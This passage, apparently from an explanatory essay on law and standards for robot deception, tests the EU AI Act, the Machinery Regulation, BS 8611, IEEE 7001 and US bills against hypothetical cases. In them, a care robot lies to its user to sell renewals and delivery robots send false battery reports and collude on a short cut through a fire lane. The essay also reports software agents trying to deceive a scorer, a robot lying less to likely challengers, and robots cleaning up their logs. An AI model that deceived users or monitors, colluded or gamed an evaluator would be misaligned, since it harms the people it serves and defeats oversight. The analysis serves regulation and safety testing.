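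The rule against deceptive design applies to the care robot. Even if nobody designed the lie, another principle holds people responsible for what robots do, and people chose to reward renewals. The rule doesn't cover the false battery reports, because a rival robot is not a vulnerable user. Under the principles, robots should also comply with existing laws as far as practicable, so the principles cover the short cut if fire regulations do. Under the last principle, somebody should be legally responsible for each robot. At the hospital, this would identify two firms but wouldn't settle which of them is responsible for what the robots do together.

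None of this has legal force. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recalls that nobody had asked the workshop for a document, and that the academics there wanted something to show for their time. *Vulnerable users* (2017), a critique in the journal *Connection Science*, questions whether the principle on deception is correct about what robots are and how people relate to them.

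The British Standards Institution (BSI) named robotic deception as a hazard in 2016, two years before Ronald Arkin complained that researchers had no guidelines on it. The hazard appears in the first edition of BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), published that April. A news report from the time, *Do no harm, don't discriminate*, lists robot deception, addiction to robots and self-learning systems that exceed their remit among the standard's hazards. Winfield said BS 8611 was the first published standard for the ethical design of robots that he knew of. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2023 and replaced it with *BS 8611:2023* (2023), which covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones.

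BS 8611 is a guide to finding and reducing risks, so it doesn't forbid anything. The care robot's maker should have considered deception as a hazard. The standard is more useful for the delivery robots than the UK principles are, because BSI also wrote it for operators and for systems integrators, who make separate products work together. Whoever brought the two fleets onto one site would be the natural person to consider what the robots might learn from each other, though the harm to look for is still harm to people.

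IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2022, is also voluntary. Winfield led the group that drafted it. It grades a system from 0 to 5 on how well it informs each of five groups: users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. At the middle grades for users, a person can ask the robot why it just did something, and at a higher grade, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. The standard counts information as transparent only if it is honest, so a care robot that invented a message from the daughter could not get credit for its explanation once someone discovered the lie. The five groups do not include other robots, so the standard helps with the battery reports only if investigators later examine those reports.

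### What the EU forbids, and what robots must disclose

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, according to the law firm Wiggin. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must judge each case on its own facts, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

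The care robot's lie changed its user's decision, so the remaining question is how much harm it did. One unwanted month of service is probably not significant harm, but losing her savings over several years might be. Her lawyers would also have to address the word "purposefully", since the software learned the lie from its rewards. The battery reports are easier to judge because they distort a robot's behaviour, and the ban protects only people.

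Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. There is an exception when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but the Commission wants it limited to cases that leave almost no doubt. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't qualify for the exception.

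The Commission considers a single notice enough in most cases, but expects periodic reminders in riskier ones, such as those involving older people or companions that users may become attached to. Sharkey and Sharkey had doubted that such reminders would prevent attachment, and the guidelines do not resolve that doubt. Reminders would not expose the care robot's lie either, because it could announce every morning that it is a machine and then pass on the false message from the daughter.

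A more relevant requirement in the guidelines is that AI agents dealing with people should disclose whom they are acting for, which is the subject of Danaher's Cyrano de Bergerac question. A user who hears that the robot speaks for the company selling the service has a reason to phone her daughter. The Commission also notes that consumer law prohibits traders from misleading people about a product's main characteristics, which could apply to a company that hides a robot's ability to record.

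The delivery robots have no such duty to each other. The guidelines exclude exchanges between machines when the output is not meant to reach a person, as well as industrial robots in closed settings. A delivery robot that talks to a receptionist must identify itself as an AI, but the duty does not stop it from sending the other robot a false battery reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

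### Robots as machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation deals with safety. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The law firm Baker McKenzie says machines that companies put on the market before then must comply with the old directive.

If a machine's behaviour continues to evolve and it operates with some autonomy, the regulation requires a control system that keeps it within its defined task and movement space. This applies to robots that enter the fire lane if the lane is outside that space, whether they entered by accident, by design or by agreement, so an inspector doesn't need to prove collusion. Such machines must also, where relevant, tell their operators what they are going to do and why. A false battery report matters under these rules only if it creates a danger, for example because a robot that really is running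 low stops in front of an ambulance. The rules don't cover the care robot's sales pitch because it isn't a matter of machine safety.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together. It moved machinery to a list of products whose AI requirements come mainly from the law on the product. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that match those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

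The move may have opened a gap in the rules for robots. AI in a machine is high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in products on the new list, and they don't include the ban on deceptive techniques or the duty to disclose.

If a care robot uses one AI system to avoid collisions and another to talk, both rules still apply to the second system. But if a single general-purpose model does both jobs, its maker could argue that neither rule applies. A court might well reject that argument, since the Commission's guidelines list humanoid robots as covered and the legislators said they wanted to keep the level of protection consistent. The high-risk rules for machinery were due to start in August 2028, so the argument may not arise before then.

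### Proposals in the United States

In the United States, the proposal closest to the hospital case is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and not law. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline on 19 November 2026. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It doesn't mention liability, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

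If both delivery robots ran on frontier models, this proposal could help a firm whose robot lost working time to a rival's false reports. It could do so even if nobody was injured, provided that the final text counts a competitor as a third party and lost income as damage. The proposal would not help if the rival had instructed its robot to lie, because at least the rival would then have intended the action. It would also not cover robots that run on much simpler software, as the Lausanne robots did. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue an AI developer.

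California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include death or bodily injury caused by loss of control over a model, which could happen through a robot. Deception also counts, but only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A care robot that deceives its user, or a delivery robot that deceives its rival, doesn't meet that description.

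### Deception that no rule counts

The table applies the rules to the three acts in the two cases.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Care robot's lie | False battery reports | Short cut through the fire lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles | Voluntary | Covered | Not covered | Covered if it breaks a law |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary | Covered as a hazard | Only if people may be harmed | Covered as a hazard |
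| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Covered | Only through investigators | Only through investigators |
| AI Act, ban on deceptive techniques | In force | Covered if harm is significant | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, duty to disclose | In force | Covers only the robot's machine nature | Not covered | Not covered |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not covered | Only if dangerous | Covered if outside the robots' permitted space |
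| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if it harms a third party |

Most of these rules protect people from machines, so they cover deception between machines only when it harms someone. There is a good case for keeping that limit. A general ban on false signals between robots would stop a boxing robot from feinting, which wrongs nobody, and a security robot from misleading a thief's drone, which it may need to do. Regulators would also have to police an enormous number of harmless exchanges.

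But waiting for harm works badly when the deceived machine's job is to prevent harm. The two robots in the fire lane hurt nobody until there is a fire, and by then their warnings to each other may have hidden the problem for months. Lawmakers could pass a narrower rule that prohibits false reports to any system that inspects, allocates shared resources or protects people. A hospital can put the same rule in its contracts with both firms without waiting for lawmakers. It can also add a penalty for false battery readings, though the penalty would work only if somebody could detect them.

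### Recording what the robot knew

In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses and does, along with the relevant parts of its internal state, and timestamp each entry. Winfield and colleagues later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots.

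Suppose a delivery robot reports 8% charge when its battery is at 71%. An investigator could not tell from the message alone whether this was an honest mistake. If the robot's recorder shows that its gauge also read 8%, the gauge was faulty and the mistake was honest. If the gauge read 71%, the robot had the correct figure and reported a false one. To show that the report was meant to mislead, the investigator would also need a record of how the robot chose it. A planner that compares predicted outcomes can provide one, but a network that turns sensor readings directly into messages may have no such process to record.

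Collusion is harder to reconstruct because each recorder holds only half of the evidence. Investigators would need both firms' records, in comparable formats and with synchronized clocks. The robots' own software must also be unable to edit the records.

EU law already requires part of this. Under the Machinery Regulation, machines with evolving behaviour must be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Authorities can ask for it only to check that the machine complies. The robots' dispute over the charger probably would not be recorded, because it is not a decision about safety. The requirements due by August 2028 must also reflect the AI Act's rules on automatic logs.

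The evidence that recorders would work against deception is indirect. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues proposed staging mock accidents to see how investigators would use one. The investigation of the July 2026 incident is a larger test of the same idea, though with software agents. Records of the agents' actions and reasoning let Wijk and colleagues work out who had recruited whom and why agents joined the attack. The records didn't stop the attack, and there were too many for three people to read without help from AI. The agents also wrongly believed that a scorer would check the records of their work, and spent days trying to deceive it. Robots that know about a recorder might also try to make their records look innocent, so the recorder should store raw sensor readings as well as the robot's own account.

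### Testing robots together

A recorder helps after something has gone wrong. To find problems earlier, testers can put robots from different makers on a copy of the site, give them an incentive to compete or collude, and compare their messages with their recorded readings. The best evidence for testing such robots together comes from driving simulations by Hammond and colleagues, where failures appeared only when models trained on different countries' rules met.

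Other experiments show that testers need to check whether robots' messages, such as the light signals of Mitri's robots, are true, and not just count them. Testers should also make sure that a robot can't recognise a test or an inspector, since Wagner's card-playing robot learned to lie less to players who were likely to challenge it. None of these experiments shows that a robot that passes a group test will stay honest at work, especially if it keeps learning.

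The number of combinations is a practical obstacle to testing. With ten makers there are 55 pairs of robots, counting pairs from the same maker, and 220 groups of three. When one maker updates its software, the test results for ten of the pairs are out of date. Rare deception also takes many trials to find. If a pair of robots deceives in one encounter out of a hundred, a test of 100 independent encounters has a 37% chance of missing it, and testers need 299 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

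The July 2026 amendment makes such tests legally possible in Europe. Once member states have adopted detailed rules for the tests and notified the Commission, they may allow companies to test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions. But a maker has little reason to volunteer for a test that might show its robot lying to a competitor's, so the hospital would probably have to demand one before letting either fleet in.
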